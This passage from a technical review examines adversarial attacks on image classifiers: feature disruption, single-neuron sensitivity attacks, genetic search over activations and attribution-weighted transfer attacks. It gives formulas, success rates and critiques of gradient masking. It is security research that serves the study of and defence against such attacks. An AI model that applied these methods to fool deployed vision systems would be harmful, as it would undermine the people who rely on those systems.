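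Extra steps bring ordinary PGD closer to FDA on one of the two measures. With a budget of 16 and 20 steps, PGD pushed Inception-V3's original label down to an average rank of 755, against 817 for FDA. But the labels that replaced it had an average rank of 98 before the attack with PGD, compared with 616 with FDA. An attack does not seem to need to target hidden units to push the original class far down the ranking, but PGD tends to replace it with a related class.

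### Defended networks and the number of steps

One set of tests shows how much FDA depends on taking several steps. The target was an Inception-V3 whose adversarial training was meant to withstand attacks of only one or two steps. The budget was always 8, and the researchers varied how the attack spent it:

| Steps | Fooling rate, PGD | Fooling rate, FDA |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 8 | 11.5% | 9.1% |
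| Two steps of 4 | 88.5% | 86.5% |
| Five steps of 2 | 97.9% | 99.7% |

Since FDA keeps the same support set throughout, the improvement must come from recomputing the gradient. PGD improved in almost the same way, which suggests the training had mainly made the first gradient misleading for any attack that started from the clean image.

FDA did less well against adversarial logit pairing, a defence that trains a network to give a clean picture and its attacked version similar class scores. With a budget of 8 and five steps, PGD fooled the defended ResNet-50 on 85.0% of pictures. A variant that directly pushes the predicted class's score below the highest score among the other classes fooled it on 87.2%, and FDA fooled it on 80.0%. FDA had already reached 80.3% with two larger steps, so the additional steps did not help.

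The defence had already failed by then. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps with a budget of 16 and reduced the accuracy of a network trained this way to 0.1%. They found that the training had made the loss bumpier around the pictures, so attacks needed more steps but still succeeded. The comparison between FDA and PGD therefore measures how fast each attack progresses on a bumpy loss surface, and it does not show which would do better with enough time.

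FDA has a more serious weakness against a network trained with the PGD-based method of Mądry and colleagues on small pictures from ten classes. With a budget of 8 and ten steps, FDA changed the label of only 7% of pictures, while PGD changed 20% and the rival-based variant 29%. Doubling both the budget and the number of steps raised these figures to 32%, 39% and 70%. These results, from the supplement by Ganeshan and colleagues, contradict the claim in their introduction that FDA consistently outperforms existing attacks even against adversarial training.

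A possible reason is that, in measurements by Hou and colleagues, activations in the adversarially trained network moved far less under attack than those in the ordinary one. When an attacker can shift the hidden layers only slightly, it is probably more effective to concentrate the whole shift on the units that determine the label. FDA instead targets every layer and every unit that was active on the clean picture, including units that have little effect on the label.

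Another group of defences alters the picture before it reaches the network, for example by compressing or blurring it. Which attack did better against these defences depended on the budget. On Inception-ResNet-V2 with JPEG compression, a budget of 16 and ten steps, FDA changed 96.2% of labels and PGD 79.8%. On Inception-V3 with the same compression, a budget of 8 and five steps, FDA changed 52.4% and PGD 68.8%.

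### Reaching models that the attacker cannot see

In transfer tests reported in the supplement, with a budget of 16, FDA perturbations made on VGG-16 fooled Inception-V3 on 90.9% of pictures, compared with 68.1% for PGD. Perturbations made on ResNet-152 fooled it on 56.6%, compared with 32.5%. But PGD is a weak comparison for transfer. Adding momentum to an output-based attack raised the rates to 90% and 61%, about the same as FDA in the first case and better in the second. Later attacks that weight units by importance transferred much better than FDA. *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) reports 83.5% for its attack and 42.4% for FDA between two Inception networks.

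FDA's strongest result comes from image captioning. The captioning system Show-and-Tell builds on an Inception-V3 network first trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Its developers then fine-tuned that network for two million training steps to help produce captions. Ganeshan and colleagues made their perturbations using only the original classifier, not the fine-tuned network or the part that writes the text. This grey-box attack is realistic because many developers start from a public model.

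They scored the captions with CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption's wording agrees with captions that people wrote for the same picture. The clean pictures scored 103.2. The table gives the scores after each attack:

| Budget and steps | PGD | PGD towards the least likely class | Output-based attack with momentum | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, five steps | 71.7 | 80.4 | 63.2 | 16.3 |
| 8, ten steps | 48.0 | 47.1 | 49.2 | 4.9 |
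| 16, twenty steps | 35.3 | 23.6 | 38.3 | 3.4 |

The system's captions for pure white noise scored 2.8. FDA with a budget of 8 therefore left captions hardly more accurate than those for noise. With a budget of 4, it did more damage than any of the output-based attacks with 16. SPICE, which focuses on whether the caption names the right objects and relations, fell from 18.1 to 2.0 under FDA with a budget of 8 and to 9.6 under PGD.

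Ganeshan and colleagues attribute the difference to the aim of each attack. An output-based attack may shift the features just far enough to suggest a similar object, and a caption about such an object still shares many words with the correct one. FDA is designed to remove the evidence for the original content in every layer. The ranks in the classification tests fit this account, since PGD usually replaced the label with one that already ranked fairly high in the network's original prediction.

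They also attacked the captioning system with full access to it. FDA reduced the CIDEr score from 94.9 to 4.1, while an attack designed for captioning reduced it to 10.8. The two attacks did about equally well on other metrics. The specialised attack can also make the system write a caption of the attacker's choice, which FDA cannot do.

Attacks on hidden units can also be used against style transfer networks, which repaint a photograph in the manner of a given painting. Some of these networks produce the new image in a single forward pass and have no class scores, so an attacker can't use the usual output-based loss. FDA needs only activations, and Ganeshan and colleagues applied it to such networks without changing the objective. The repainted images lost fine detail and the edges of objects, though the evidence consists of example images without quantitative measurements.

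All the rival attacks in the captioning test targeted the network's output. An attack like Zhou and colleagues', which pushes activations away from their clean values without separating units above the average from those below it, might also have ruined the captions. The test is good evidence that attacking many hidden layers damages other uses of a network more than attacking its label does, but it cannot show how much of FDA's effect comes from its choice of units.

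## One Neuron to Fool Them All (2020): attacking through a single sensitive unit

FDA changes nearly every active unit in a network at once, which makes it hard to tell whether the choice of units matters. In *One Neuron to Fool Them All*, Suri and Evans (2020) instead target one hidden unit at a time. They pick units whose output would need to change very little to flip the label, regardless of how active those units are.

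### How far a unit must move

Suri and Evans define a unit's sensitivity on a given picture, written Δ, as the smallest change δ to the unit's output, up or down, that makes the network label the picture differently. The later layers run as usual on the changed output. A small Δ means a very sensitive unit.

In the last hidden layer, Δ has a simple formula. Adding δ to unit i changes m, the correct class's lead over a rival, to

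m + δ · (wᵧᵢ − wₖᵢ)

where wᵧᵢ and wₖᵢ are, as before, the unit's weights to the correct class and the rival. The label is on the point of flipping when the new lead equals zero, which happens at

δ = m / (wₖᵢ − wᵧᵢ)

With more than two classes, each rival class gives its own δ, and Δ is the one closest to zero. The attacker has to lower the unit's output if the value is negative and raise it if the value is positive.

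Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, had already used "sensitivity" for a different quantity, the average distance that a unit's output moves when an attack alters the picture. Δ is the distance the output would have to move for an attack through that unit to succeed. Choosing a single unit to attack through requires both numbers, because the unit must be able to move the required distance.

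### An example with three units

In this example, a network has two classes, "cat" and "dog", and three units in its last hidden layer, D, E and F. For a picture of a cat, the cat score is 6 · 0.5 + 3 · 1.0 − 0.8 · 1.0 = 5.2 and the dog score is 6 · 0.3 + 3 · 0.2 + 0.8 · 1.0 = 3.2, so "cat" leads by 2.0.

| Unit | Activation | Weight to cat | Weight to dog | Change needed | New activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
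| D | 6.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −10 | impossible |
| E | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | −2.5 | 0.5 |
| F | 0.8 | −1.0 | 1.0 | +1.0 | 1.8 |

D is the most active unit, but it would have to fall by 10 to flip the label, and a ReLU unit at 6 can fall only by 6. Silencing it would remove 1.2 from the lead, consistent with the suppression bound derived earlier. E can flip the label by falling. F is the least active unit and the most sensitive, and the attacker has to raise it to flip the label. In this example, ranking the units by activity gives the opposite order from ranking them by sensitivity.

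The lead is the same for all three units, so the weights alone decide their order. Any other cat picture with "dog" as the rival would rank F first, then E, then D, whatever their activations. In the last layer, the picture therefore has little effect on the sensitivity ranking beyond determining which rival is easiest to reach. Ranking by activity does not use these weights.

The same reasoning applies to an attacker who edits weights instead of pictures. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (Evans and Tanner, 2026; a different Evans) gives a bound which implies that a change to the last layer's weights must have length at least m / (√2 · ‖a‖) to flip the label, where ‖a‖ is the length of the activation vector. In the example, this minimum is about 0.21. D's high activation matters a great deal to this attacker because it lets a small change to D's weights have a large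 effect on the scores.

### Finding a picture that moves the unit

An attacker who can change only pixels has to find a picture that produces the required change. Suri and Evans search for an x′ on which the real network gives the same output as an altered network gives on the original picture:

minimise ‖f(x′) − f̃(x)‖ within the budget

Here f is the network's output and f̃ is the output after adding Δ to the chosen unit. The idea resembles the attack by Sabour and colleagues, which imitates the activations of a guide picture, except that the target here is the original picture's own activations with one number changed.

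The code that Suri (2020) released does this in the last hidden layer instead of at the output. One part of its loss measures how far the whole layer is from the target, and the other, weighted ten times as heavily, measures how far the chosen unit is from its target value. The whole-layer part discourages side effects like the one that spoiled the attack on A in the small network, where B rose as A fell. By default, the code also uses the output loss to judge which altered picture is best.

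Reaching the target exactly would only produce a tie, because Δ is the change that brings the lead to zero. The label flips only if the unit goes past the target or changes in other units also reduce the lead.

Suri's code suggests that the attack raises units' activations rather than lowers them. The code treats a unit as having reached its target when its activation is at least the original value plus the shift, which makes sense only if the shift is positive. In the example, the attack would then raise F, the unit that favours "dog", adding evidence for a rival class instead of removing evidence for the correct one.

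The code also adjusts Δ before ranking the units. It subtracts the unit's average activation over the dataset and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how much the activation varies between pictures. The division makes sense because a shift of 1 is easier for a unit that often varies by 5 than for one that rarely varies by 0.1. The subtraction is harder to justify. It favours units that are usually active, so activity does affect the choice, but as an average over many pictures.

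To use several units, the attacker runs a separate attack on each of the k most sensitive ones. The attack counts as a success if any of the k altered pictures changes the label.

### Success rates

Suri and Evans tested VGG-19 networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet. For comparison, they ran PGD with 100 steps and 20 random restarts. Each pixel value could change by at most 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Two of the networks for each dataset were adversarially trained, one against changes limited per pixel (L∞) and one against changes limited in total length (L2). The table gives the percentage of inputs on which each attack succeeded under the per-pixel limit.

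| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD | 1 unit | 4 units | 8 units | 16 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 93.0 | 99.9 | 34.1 | 74.9 | 96.6 | 99.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2-trained | 86.7 | 71.2 | 13.3 | 38.4 | 50.8 | 66.7 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞-trained | 78.3 | 50.7 | 15.7 | 33.2 | 41.2 | 47.9 |
| ImageNet, standard | 76.1 | 99.9 | 98.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ImageNet, L2-trained | 57.9 | 66.5 | 34.9 | 48.1 | 50.8 | 52.4 |
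| ImageNet, L∞-trained | 62.4 | 62.3 | 31.9 | 44.4 | 47.4 | 48.6 |

On the standard ImageNet network, attacking through a single unit nearly always succeeded, perhaps because one of the 999 rival classes usually has a score close to that of the correct class. On the standard CIFAR-10 network, attacking through one unit succeeded on about a third of the inputs, and using sixteen units matched PGD.

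Part of that rise comes from having more tries. If each attack had an independent 34.1% chance, then 4, 8 and 16 attempts would succeed at least once on 81%, 96% and 99.9% of inputs, close to the measured rates. PGD also had 20 tries through its restarts, so the comparison between the two attacks is reasonably fair. On the L∞-trained CIFAR-10 network, however, the same calculation gives 93% for sixteen units, while the measured rate is 47.9%. On that network, if attacks through the most sensitive units fail on an image, attacks through the next few usually fail too.

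Under the L2 budget, results on the standard CIFAR-10 network were similar, with success rates of 33.0% for one unit, 97.7% for sixteen and 97.8% for PGD. On the L2-trained ImageNet network, the reported rate falls from 48.1% with four units to 46.0% with eight. This can't be right as described, because an attack counts as successful if it works through any one of the units, so adding units can't lower the rate unless the tests used different pictures or settings. The figures for the defended ImageNet networks are best read as approximate.

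Suri and Evans tested whether the choice of unit matters by attacking each of the 512 units in the last hidden layer of VGG-19 separately, in order of Δ. On both adversarially trained networks, the attack succeeded less often as Δ rose, up to about the 400th unit. This is better evidence for a selection rule than Ganeshan and colleagues offer for FDA, because only the choice of unit changes between tests.

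The pattern does not hold beyond the 400th unit. The activations of those units hardly vary across the dataset, so a real picture is unlikely to produce the shift that the attack targets. Attacks on these units still found pictures that changed the label, so a changed label does not prove that the chosen unit caused the change. The released code has an option to record how often a unit reaches its target, but the paper does not report those rates.

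### Removing the sensitive units

Suri and Evans initially hoped that deleting sensitive units would make a network more robust. They averaged each unit's Δ over the training pictures and removed the most sensitive units, those with the lowest averages. Removing 20% of the units lowered accuracy by 9 percentage points and robustness by 3. No other percentage improved robustness while keeping the network accurate. When they started with the least sensitive units instead, they could remove nearly half with almost no effect. The standard and adversarially trained networks showed the same trend.

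The formula for Δ helps explain this. A unit whose weights to two classes differ widely is both sensitive and useful for telling those classes apart. Deleting it can reduce the correct class's lead, which is the numerator of Δ for every other unit. A smaller lead therefore makes the remaining units more sensitive.

These results are difficult to check with the published code because Suri's pruning script rejects every selection method it is meant to accept and stops with an error. The experiment must have used another version.

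### A network trained to have low sensitivity

Suri and Evans then tried to prevent sensitive units from forming during training. They first rewarded large values of Δ directly, but training could raise Δ simply by inflating the network's scores or shrinking its weights. They instead used two penalties, one on the largest weight differences between classes and one on units that supply a large share of the lead. This training uses no attacked pictures, so it takes hardly longer than ordinary training.

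The resulting VGG-19 had a clean accuracy of 92.9% on CIFAR-10, almost the same as the standard network. PGD with the per-pixel budget fooled it on 49.5% of inputs, compared with 50.7% for the L∞-trained network, which had a clean accuracy of 78.3%. Based on these figures, Suri and Evans describe their network as the more robust of the two.

The paper's own attack reverses that ranking. When it targeted sixteen units, it succeeded on 66.9% of inputs for the low-sensitivity network and 47.9% for the L∞-trained one. With only four units, it succeeded on 56.9% of inputs for the low-sensitivity network, more than PGD did.

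*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) points out that a failed attack can mean either that the network is robust or that the attack is too weak. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, because it produces one. At least 66.9% of the inputs therefore had an adversarial example within the budget, and PGD failed to find one for at least 17% of all inputs. The true share could be higher than 66.9% if the two attacks fooled different inputs. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends comparing attacks input by input for this reason.

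Gradient masking is a likely explanation. The term describes a network that still has adversarial examples nearby but whose gradients no longer lead an attacker to them. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, show how this can happen with cross-entropy, the loss that PGD normally uses. Its gradient with respect to the picture is

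(pᵧ − 1) · ∇ₓ sᵧ + Σ pₖ · ∇ₓ sₖ, summed over the rival classes k

where s is a class's score and p is the probability that the network assigns to it. When the network is almost certain, pᵧ is close to 1, every pₖ is close to 0, and the whole gradient nearly vanishes. With two classes, a lead of 20 gives the rival a probability of about two billionths. At a lead of 200 the probability is too small for an ordinary 32-bit number, and the computer stores it as zero. Multiplying all the scores by a constant can cause this without changing a single label.

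Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a published CIFAR-10 defence. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero, so PGD was ineffective, but PGD worked much better when they divided the scores by a constant. An attack on hidden activations avoids this problem because it doesn't compute its gradient from the output probabilities.

Neither training penalty prevents the network from inflating its scores. The first depends only on the weights, and the second divides each unit's contribution by the sum of the activations, so multiplying all the activations by ten would increase the scores about tenfold without changing either penalty. Suri and Evans did not report the size of the scores or try PGD with a different loss, so it is unknown whether this happened.

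The paper gives no figures, but perturbations made on a standard network worked well against the low-sensitivity one, which is another hint that its gradients are masked. Suri and Evans suspect that the two networks have similar boundaries between classes. Carlini and colleagues advise checking that transferred attacks succeed less often than white-box ones, since transferred attacks use another model's gradients to get around masked ones.

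Later papers report the same kind of failure. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients in networks that were trained on voting data and often gave one class a probability of exactly 1. Networks trained with a method from *Neural Uncertainty Principle* (2026) strongly resisted standard gradient attacks, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero under an attack using a loss that Croce and Hein designed to be unaffected by the scale of the scores. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) write that PGD with cross-entropy "frequently overestimates" robustness. They trace the problem to rounding errors that depend on the gap between the two highest scores.

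Zimmermann and colleagues offer a way to detect a weak attack without inventing a stronger one. They replace only a network's last layer, training a new one for each test image so that at least one adversarial example must exist within the allowed perturbation size. An attack that often fails to find one is too weak to support a claim of robustness. The attacks used to evaluate 11 of 13 published defences failed this test.

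Masked gradients would explain why PGD did poorly, but not why the network remained vulnerable when nearly all its units had a high Δ. The adversarially trained network was much harder to fool than the standard one, even though their Δ values had about the same spread. This is probably because changing the pixels changes its units' activations less, which Δ does not measure. Hou and colleagues' measurements of another adversarially trained network suggest this explanation.

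## Searching with activations but no gradients (2021), and what each level of access permits

Suri and Evans ranked hidden units by how the later layers use them, so their attack needs access to those layers. In *Exploiting neuron activation values for creating adversarial examples* (van der Blij, 2021), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, the attacker instead records which activations are typical of each class. The attacker then searches, without using gradients, for an input whose activations seem typical of the wrong class.

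### How activations differ by class

Van der Blij first trained a network with a single hidden ReLU unit to tell three species of iris apart from four measurements of each flower. It was right 97% of the time. The unit's activation was zero for every flower of the first species, about 3 on average for the second and just above 6 for the third. When the network mislabelled a flower, the activation was typical of the species it wrongly chose.

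An attacker must lower this unit's activation to make a flower of the third species pass for the second, and raise it from zero to make the first species pass for the second. The unit determines the label in both cases, but an attacker who ranked units by activity would overlook it when it starts at zero.

The pattern held in larger networks. Across 40 networks trained on four datasets, van der Blij compared each unit's activations for every pair of classes and found a statistically significant difference in 89% of cases. However, even slight differences are statistically significant in a large dataset.

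### The genetic search

A genetic algorithm keeps a small population of candidate solutions, combines the best ones, makes random changes and repeats. Van der Blij's version works as follows, with all input values scaled to run from 0 to 1:

1. Before the attack, run labelled data through the network. For each hidden unit and each class, estimate how common each activation value is.
2. Run six candidate versions of the input through the network and give each a fitness score based on its activations.
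3. Keep the two fittest candidates as parents.
4. Create new candidates by mixing the parents. If the parents' values for one input differ by d, draw the new value at random from a range that extends 0.366 · d beyond the parents' values on either side.
5. Give each value in the new candidates a 10% chance of a random change, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05.
6. Return to step 2. Stop after 100 generations, keeping track of any candidates that changed the label.

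To compute the fitness, the attacker looks up how common each unit's current activation is in each class and converts the answers into class probabilities. Multiplying these across all the hidden units and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives one probability per class, p. The fitness is

F = (highest p among the wrong classes) − (p of the correct class)

Suppose there are two classes and two units. One unit's activation gives the correct class a probability of 0.75, and the other's gives it 0.6. The products are 0.75 · 0.6 = 0.45 for the correct class and 0.25 · 0.4 = 0.10 for the wrong one, which rescale to 0.82 and 0.18, so the fitness is −0.64. If a new candidate lowers the two units' probabilities for the correct class to 0.4 and 0.5, the products are 0.20 and 0.30, which rescale to 0.4 and 0.6, and the fitness rises to 0.2.

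Multiplying the probabilities treats the units as independent evidence, which they rarely are. If ten units respond to the same feature and each gives a class a probability of 60%, their combined probability for that class would be 98%. Van der Blij found that the combined probability often came close to 1 and suggested that classifying inputs this way might make a network more robust. However, some of that certainty probably comes from counting the same evidence repeatedly.

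The fitness function contains no term for the size of the perturbation. Each mutation is small, but the changes can accumulate over 100 generations.

### Success rates and perturbation size

The tests used two medical datasets, with 8 and 30 measurements per patient, and two sets of greyscale images, one of handwritten digits (8 by 8 pixels) and one of clothing (28 by 28 pixels). All the networks were small, with two fully connected hidden layers of 15 to 100 units each. For each dataset, van der Blij trained five networks normally and five on a mixture of clean and PGD-attacked inputs. The table averages the results over all these networks.

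| Attack | How it searches | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| C&W | Gradient steps that weigh success against distance | Nearly 100% |
| Genetic search | Random changes scored by hidden activations | 79% |
| RFGSM | A random step, then one gradient step | 64% |
| BIM | Several small FGSM steps | 44% |
| DeepFool | Steps towards the nearest class boundary, treating the network as linear | 40% |
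| FGSM | One gradient step | 25% |

These figures do not show that the genetic search is better than the four attacks below it, because every attack ran with its default settings, without a shared perturbation budget, and the genetic search made relatively large changes on all four datasets. DeepFool changed pixels in much the same pattern as C&W but often failed to change the label, so it may have stopped just short of the decision boundary.

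The C&W attack, which comes from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, shows how much the allowed distance matters. It minimises

distance + c · loss

where the loss measures how far the input is from being misclassified, and a search finds a suitable c for each input. When van der Blij fixed c instead, the attack rarely succeeded at 0.001. Larger values raised both the success rate and the average distance. The thesis recommends adding a distance term to the genetic search too. Its conclusion calls the quality of the search's adversarial examples comparable to that of the other attacks, but its own measurements show that C&W succeeded more often and generally with smaller changes.

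On the diabetes dataset, there was also little accuracy to reduce. The five normally trained networks were right on 65% of test patients on average, about what always answering "no diabetes" would score on the full dataset.

Adversarial training reduced the genetic search's success rate by 42 percentage points on the digits and by 27 on the diabetes data, but by only 9 on the clothing and 2 on the breast cancer data. In a small network trained on the iris data, van der Blij found a possible reason. After adversarial training, the clean input's activations lay further from those typical of other classes, so small mutations were less likely to reach them.

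The thesis does not show whether the activations helped, because van der Blij did not run the same search with candidates scored by the network's outputs alone, as in earlier genetic attacks. Van der Blij also reported knowing of no earlier work that guided an attack with information from inside the network, but Sabour and colleagues' attack and FDA both did so.

### What each part of an attack needs

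Ranking units by activity requires only read access to activations. Van der Blij's class-based scoring also needs labelled data, though not necessarily the network's training data.

Ranking units by their contribution to the label requires more access. In the last hidden layer, the attacker can use the weights that connect each unit to the class scores. In earlier layers, the attacker needs gradients or enough access to the later layers to test the effect of changing a unit. Class-based scoring can't replace this because it scores a unit the same way whether or not the later layers use it.

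Updating the input efficiently requires gradients. Someone who can read the activations usually also has the weights needed to compute those gradients. Van der Blij had both the activations and the weights but chose not to use gradients. The method would be more useful with software that reports activations but cannot run backpropagation.

To check whether the attack has worked, the attacker needs only the output label.

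### What a gradient costs without backpropagation

An attacker without backpropagation can estimate a gradient by changing one input value at a time and running the network again. For value i, the estimate is

( f(x + h · eᵢ) − f(x − h · eᵢ) ) / 2h

Here f is the number the attacker wants to lower, h is a small amount, and eᵢ means that only value i changes. Each value takes two runs of the network. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so one gradient takes 301,056 runs, and a ten-step attack takes more than three million. With backpropagation, each gradient takes one forward and one backward pass.

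Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, made the same calculation for Inception-V3, whose larger input requires 536,406 runs per gradient. They said one run takes tens of milliseconds on a single graphics processor. Even at 10 milliseconds per run, one gradient for the smaller picture would take about 50 minutes, and ten steps would take more than eight hours.

The genetic search avoids estimating gradients, but this saves little computation on small inputs. It creates about 400 new candidates in 100 generations. On the diabetes data, with 8 inputs, estimating a gradient takes 16 runs, so the search's 400 runs would be enough for 25 gradient steps. On the clothing pictures, with 784 inputs, a single gradient takes 1,568 runs, about four times as many as the whole search.

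Attackers who see only outputs can also use methods that need fewer queries than estimating the gradient one pixel at a time. Chen and colleagues update a few pixel values at a time instead of estimating the whole gradient. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes two other approaches. One estimates the gradient from changes in random directions, each affecting every pixel at once. The other tries a random change and keeps it only if the correct class's lead shrinks. Square Attack, which makes random changes in square patches, often succeeds within a few dozen queries, according to *Random Logit Scaling* (2026). The pixel-by-pixel count therefore shows how much computation backpropagation avoids, but it is far higher than the number of queries an output-only attack needs.

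### Who has which access

| Attacker | Activations | Gradients | Checking success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Holder of downloaded weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Someone who knows only the base model | Base model only | Base model only | Only by querying the fine-tuned model |
| User who sees outputs | No | Estimates only | Yes |

The developer can run every attack described so far and usually has the labelled training data. Someone who downloads the weights can do nearly as much but may have to collect labelled examples. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

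A recent example is Clipstral, which Mistral released on 30 November 2026. It converts images, videos and text into lists of numbers that a program can compare, for instance to match a picture to the closest label. Its weights and code are downloadable, so anyone can read its hidden activations and backpropagate to the pixels. Csákány (2026) reports in *Clipstral* that the model's accuracy holds for images from 224 to 1,036 pixels. A square colour picture at the upper end has about 3.2 million input values, so estimating one gradient one value at a time, with two runs for each, would take about 6.4 million runs.

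The most capable language models are still closed, but open-weight models are not far behind. On 1 September 2026, the top four models in an index cited by Mozilla were closed and the next four had downloadable weights. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier on 3 December.

Fine-tuning often replaces the last layer, so an attacker who knows only the base model lacks the weights that connect hidden units to the new labels. The attacker can still rank units by their activity in the base model, as in FDA's grey-box attack on a captioning system. If a company offers an unchanged open model through an online service, an attacker who recognises the model can download all its weights, including the last layer.

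A user who sees only outputs may receive a score for every class or just a label. Attacks that use labels alone usually need more queries. Javeri and colleagues propose a defence that alters the returned scores to point attackers in the wrong direction while leaving the top label unchanged. This slows score-based attacks but doesn't change the information available to an attacker who uses only labels.

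None of these query attacks can target the model's hidden units, because the outputs do not show which units are active. The user needs a surrogate model to do that.

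## Weighting units by their importance (2021 and 2022): attacks that carry over to unseen models

Unlike van der Blij's search, the Feature Importance-aware Attack (FIA), which Zhibo Wang and colleagues published in 2021, weights each unit by its attribution, an estimate of how much it contributes to the correct class's score. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022) argued that FIA's estimate misses some important units, and they built the Neuron Attribution-based Attack (NAA) to correct this.

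Both attacks use a surrogate network to craft images that should also fool a target the attacker has never queried. Zhibo Wang and colleagues expected weighting units by importance to help because networks trained on the same task tend to respond to the same object, while each also picks up signals of its own, including faint noise. An attack that disturbs every unit in a layer uses part of its perturbation budget on signals that the target may not use. If the attacker can find and target the units that respond to the object, more of the damage should carry over.

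### How FIA estimates importance

FIA works on one middle layer of the surrogate. Its estimate of unit j's importance starts from ∂s/∂aⱼ, the rate at which the correct class's score s rises with that unit's activation aⱼ. An output-based attack on s already weights the units by these derivatives, so the two attacks would take the same first step if FIA computed its weights from the clean picture alone. FIA differs because it averages the derivatives over altered copies of the picture and then keeps the averages fixed.

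Zhibo Wang and colleagues average gradients over copies of a picture with random pixels missing because the gradient from a single picture is noisy. When they plotted it for VGG-16, large values were scattered over the background. The copies still show the object's shape, so units that respond to the object should have similar gradients across copies. Gradients that depend on fine detail vary and largely cancel out in the average.

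1. Make 30 copies of the picture and set each pixel to zero with a probability of 0.3.
2. For each copy, compute the gradient of s with respect to every unit in the chosen layer. Add up the 30 gradients and divide by the length of the total, which gives one weight wⱼ per unit.
3. Run the current picture through the network and compute the weighted sum of the activations.
4. Move the pixels to lower this sum, return them to the budget, and repeat from step 3.

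The quantity to minimise is

L(x′) = Σ wⱼ · aⱼ(x′), summed over all units j in the layer

Minimising L lowers the units with positive weights and raises those with negative weights.

At a masking rate of 0.5, the masks destroy too much of the object's structure and the attack succeeds much less often. Rates of 0.2 to 0.3 worked best against ordinary networks, and about 0.1 worked best against adversarially trained ones. Using more copies also helped, with diminishing returns.

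Zhibo Wang and colleagues tested the weights by comparing three objectives. The first pushed all activations away from their clean values, the second weighted them by gradients from the clean picture, and the third weighted them by the averaged gradients. The third worked best by a wide margin in every test, so FIA's success depends on averaging the gradients as well as using them.

Middle layers work best for fooling other models, because early layers have not yet separated the classes and late layers fit the surrogate too closely. Zhang and colleagues also found this with NAA, although deeper layers were best for fooling the surrogate itself.

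### Momentum

FIA moves the pixels with the momentum iterative method, which adds each new gradient to a running total of the earlier ones:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓL(xₜ) / ‖∇ₓL(xₜ)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ − α · sign(gₜ₊₁) )

The double bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of the entries' absolute values, so each step's gradient has the same overall size when it is added to the total. The factor μ sets how much of the old total remains. FIA uses μ = 1, which keeps all of it, and takes ten steps of 1.6 within a budget of 16 on the 0 to 255 scale.

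Suppose one pixel's scaled gradient is 0.003 at the first step and −0.001 at the second. PGD would reverse the pixel's direction at the second step. With momentum, the total is 0.002, so the pixel keeps moving the same way. Only a lasting change in the gradient reverses it. Momentum therefore makes the attack less sensitive to small local features of the surrogate. In the 2026 benchmark by Xiaosen Wang and colleagues, adding momentum to a ten-step output-based attack on ResNet-50 raised its success against VGG-16 from 36.5% to 57.9%. The attack still fooled ResNet-50 on 99.9% of pictures.

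An attack with momentum may not settle on the best picture within the budget, because the sign function moves every pixel by the full step however small its running total has become. In *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, Tao, Long and colleagues (2025) instead divided each pixel's running total by the square root of an average of its past squared values. They proved that this attack converges when the loss is a concave function of the picture. With a budget of 8/255 and perturbations made on a ResNet-34, it fooled Inception-V3 on 38.4% of pictures, slightly more than the 36.8% for the momentum method and well above the 20.5% for PGD.

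### Why a gradient can miss an important unit

Zhang and colleagues' main objection to FIA is saturation. A gradient measures the effect of a very small change, so it can be zero for a unit that the label depends on heavily. This happens when the unit is already so active that a small change in its activation makes no difference.

Take a layer with three units, G, H and K, and suppose the later layers compute

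score = 0.2 · G + 4 · min(H, 1) − K

where min(H, 1) is the smaller of H and 1, so raising H above 1 adds nothing. On the clean picture G is 5, H is 2 and K is 1, which gives a score of 1 + 4 − 1 = 4. Silencing G would remove 1 from the score, and silencing H would remove 4.

| Unit | Activation | Gradient at the clean picture | Average gradient from black to clean | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
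| G | 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| H | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| K | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Ranking by activity puts G first. If the three units were channels at one position, FDA would do worse, because their average activation is 2.67 and FDA would therefore lower only G and push H upward. Weighting by the gradient at the clean picture gives H no weight. Masking may not help either. If removing 30% of the pixels lowered every activation by 30%, H would fall to 1.4 and its gradient would still be zero.

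NAA avoids this by following the picture from black to full brightness. It makes n evenly spaced copies,

xₘ = (m/n) · x, for m = 1 to n

and averages the gradients over them, usually with n = 30. In the example, suppose all three activations are zero for the black image and grow steadily as the picture brightens. H is then below 1 for the first half of the path, where its gradient is 4, and above 1 for the second half, where its gradient is 0. The average is 2. Multiplying by the change in H, also 2, gives an attribution of 4, which is exactly what silencing H would remove.

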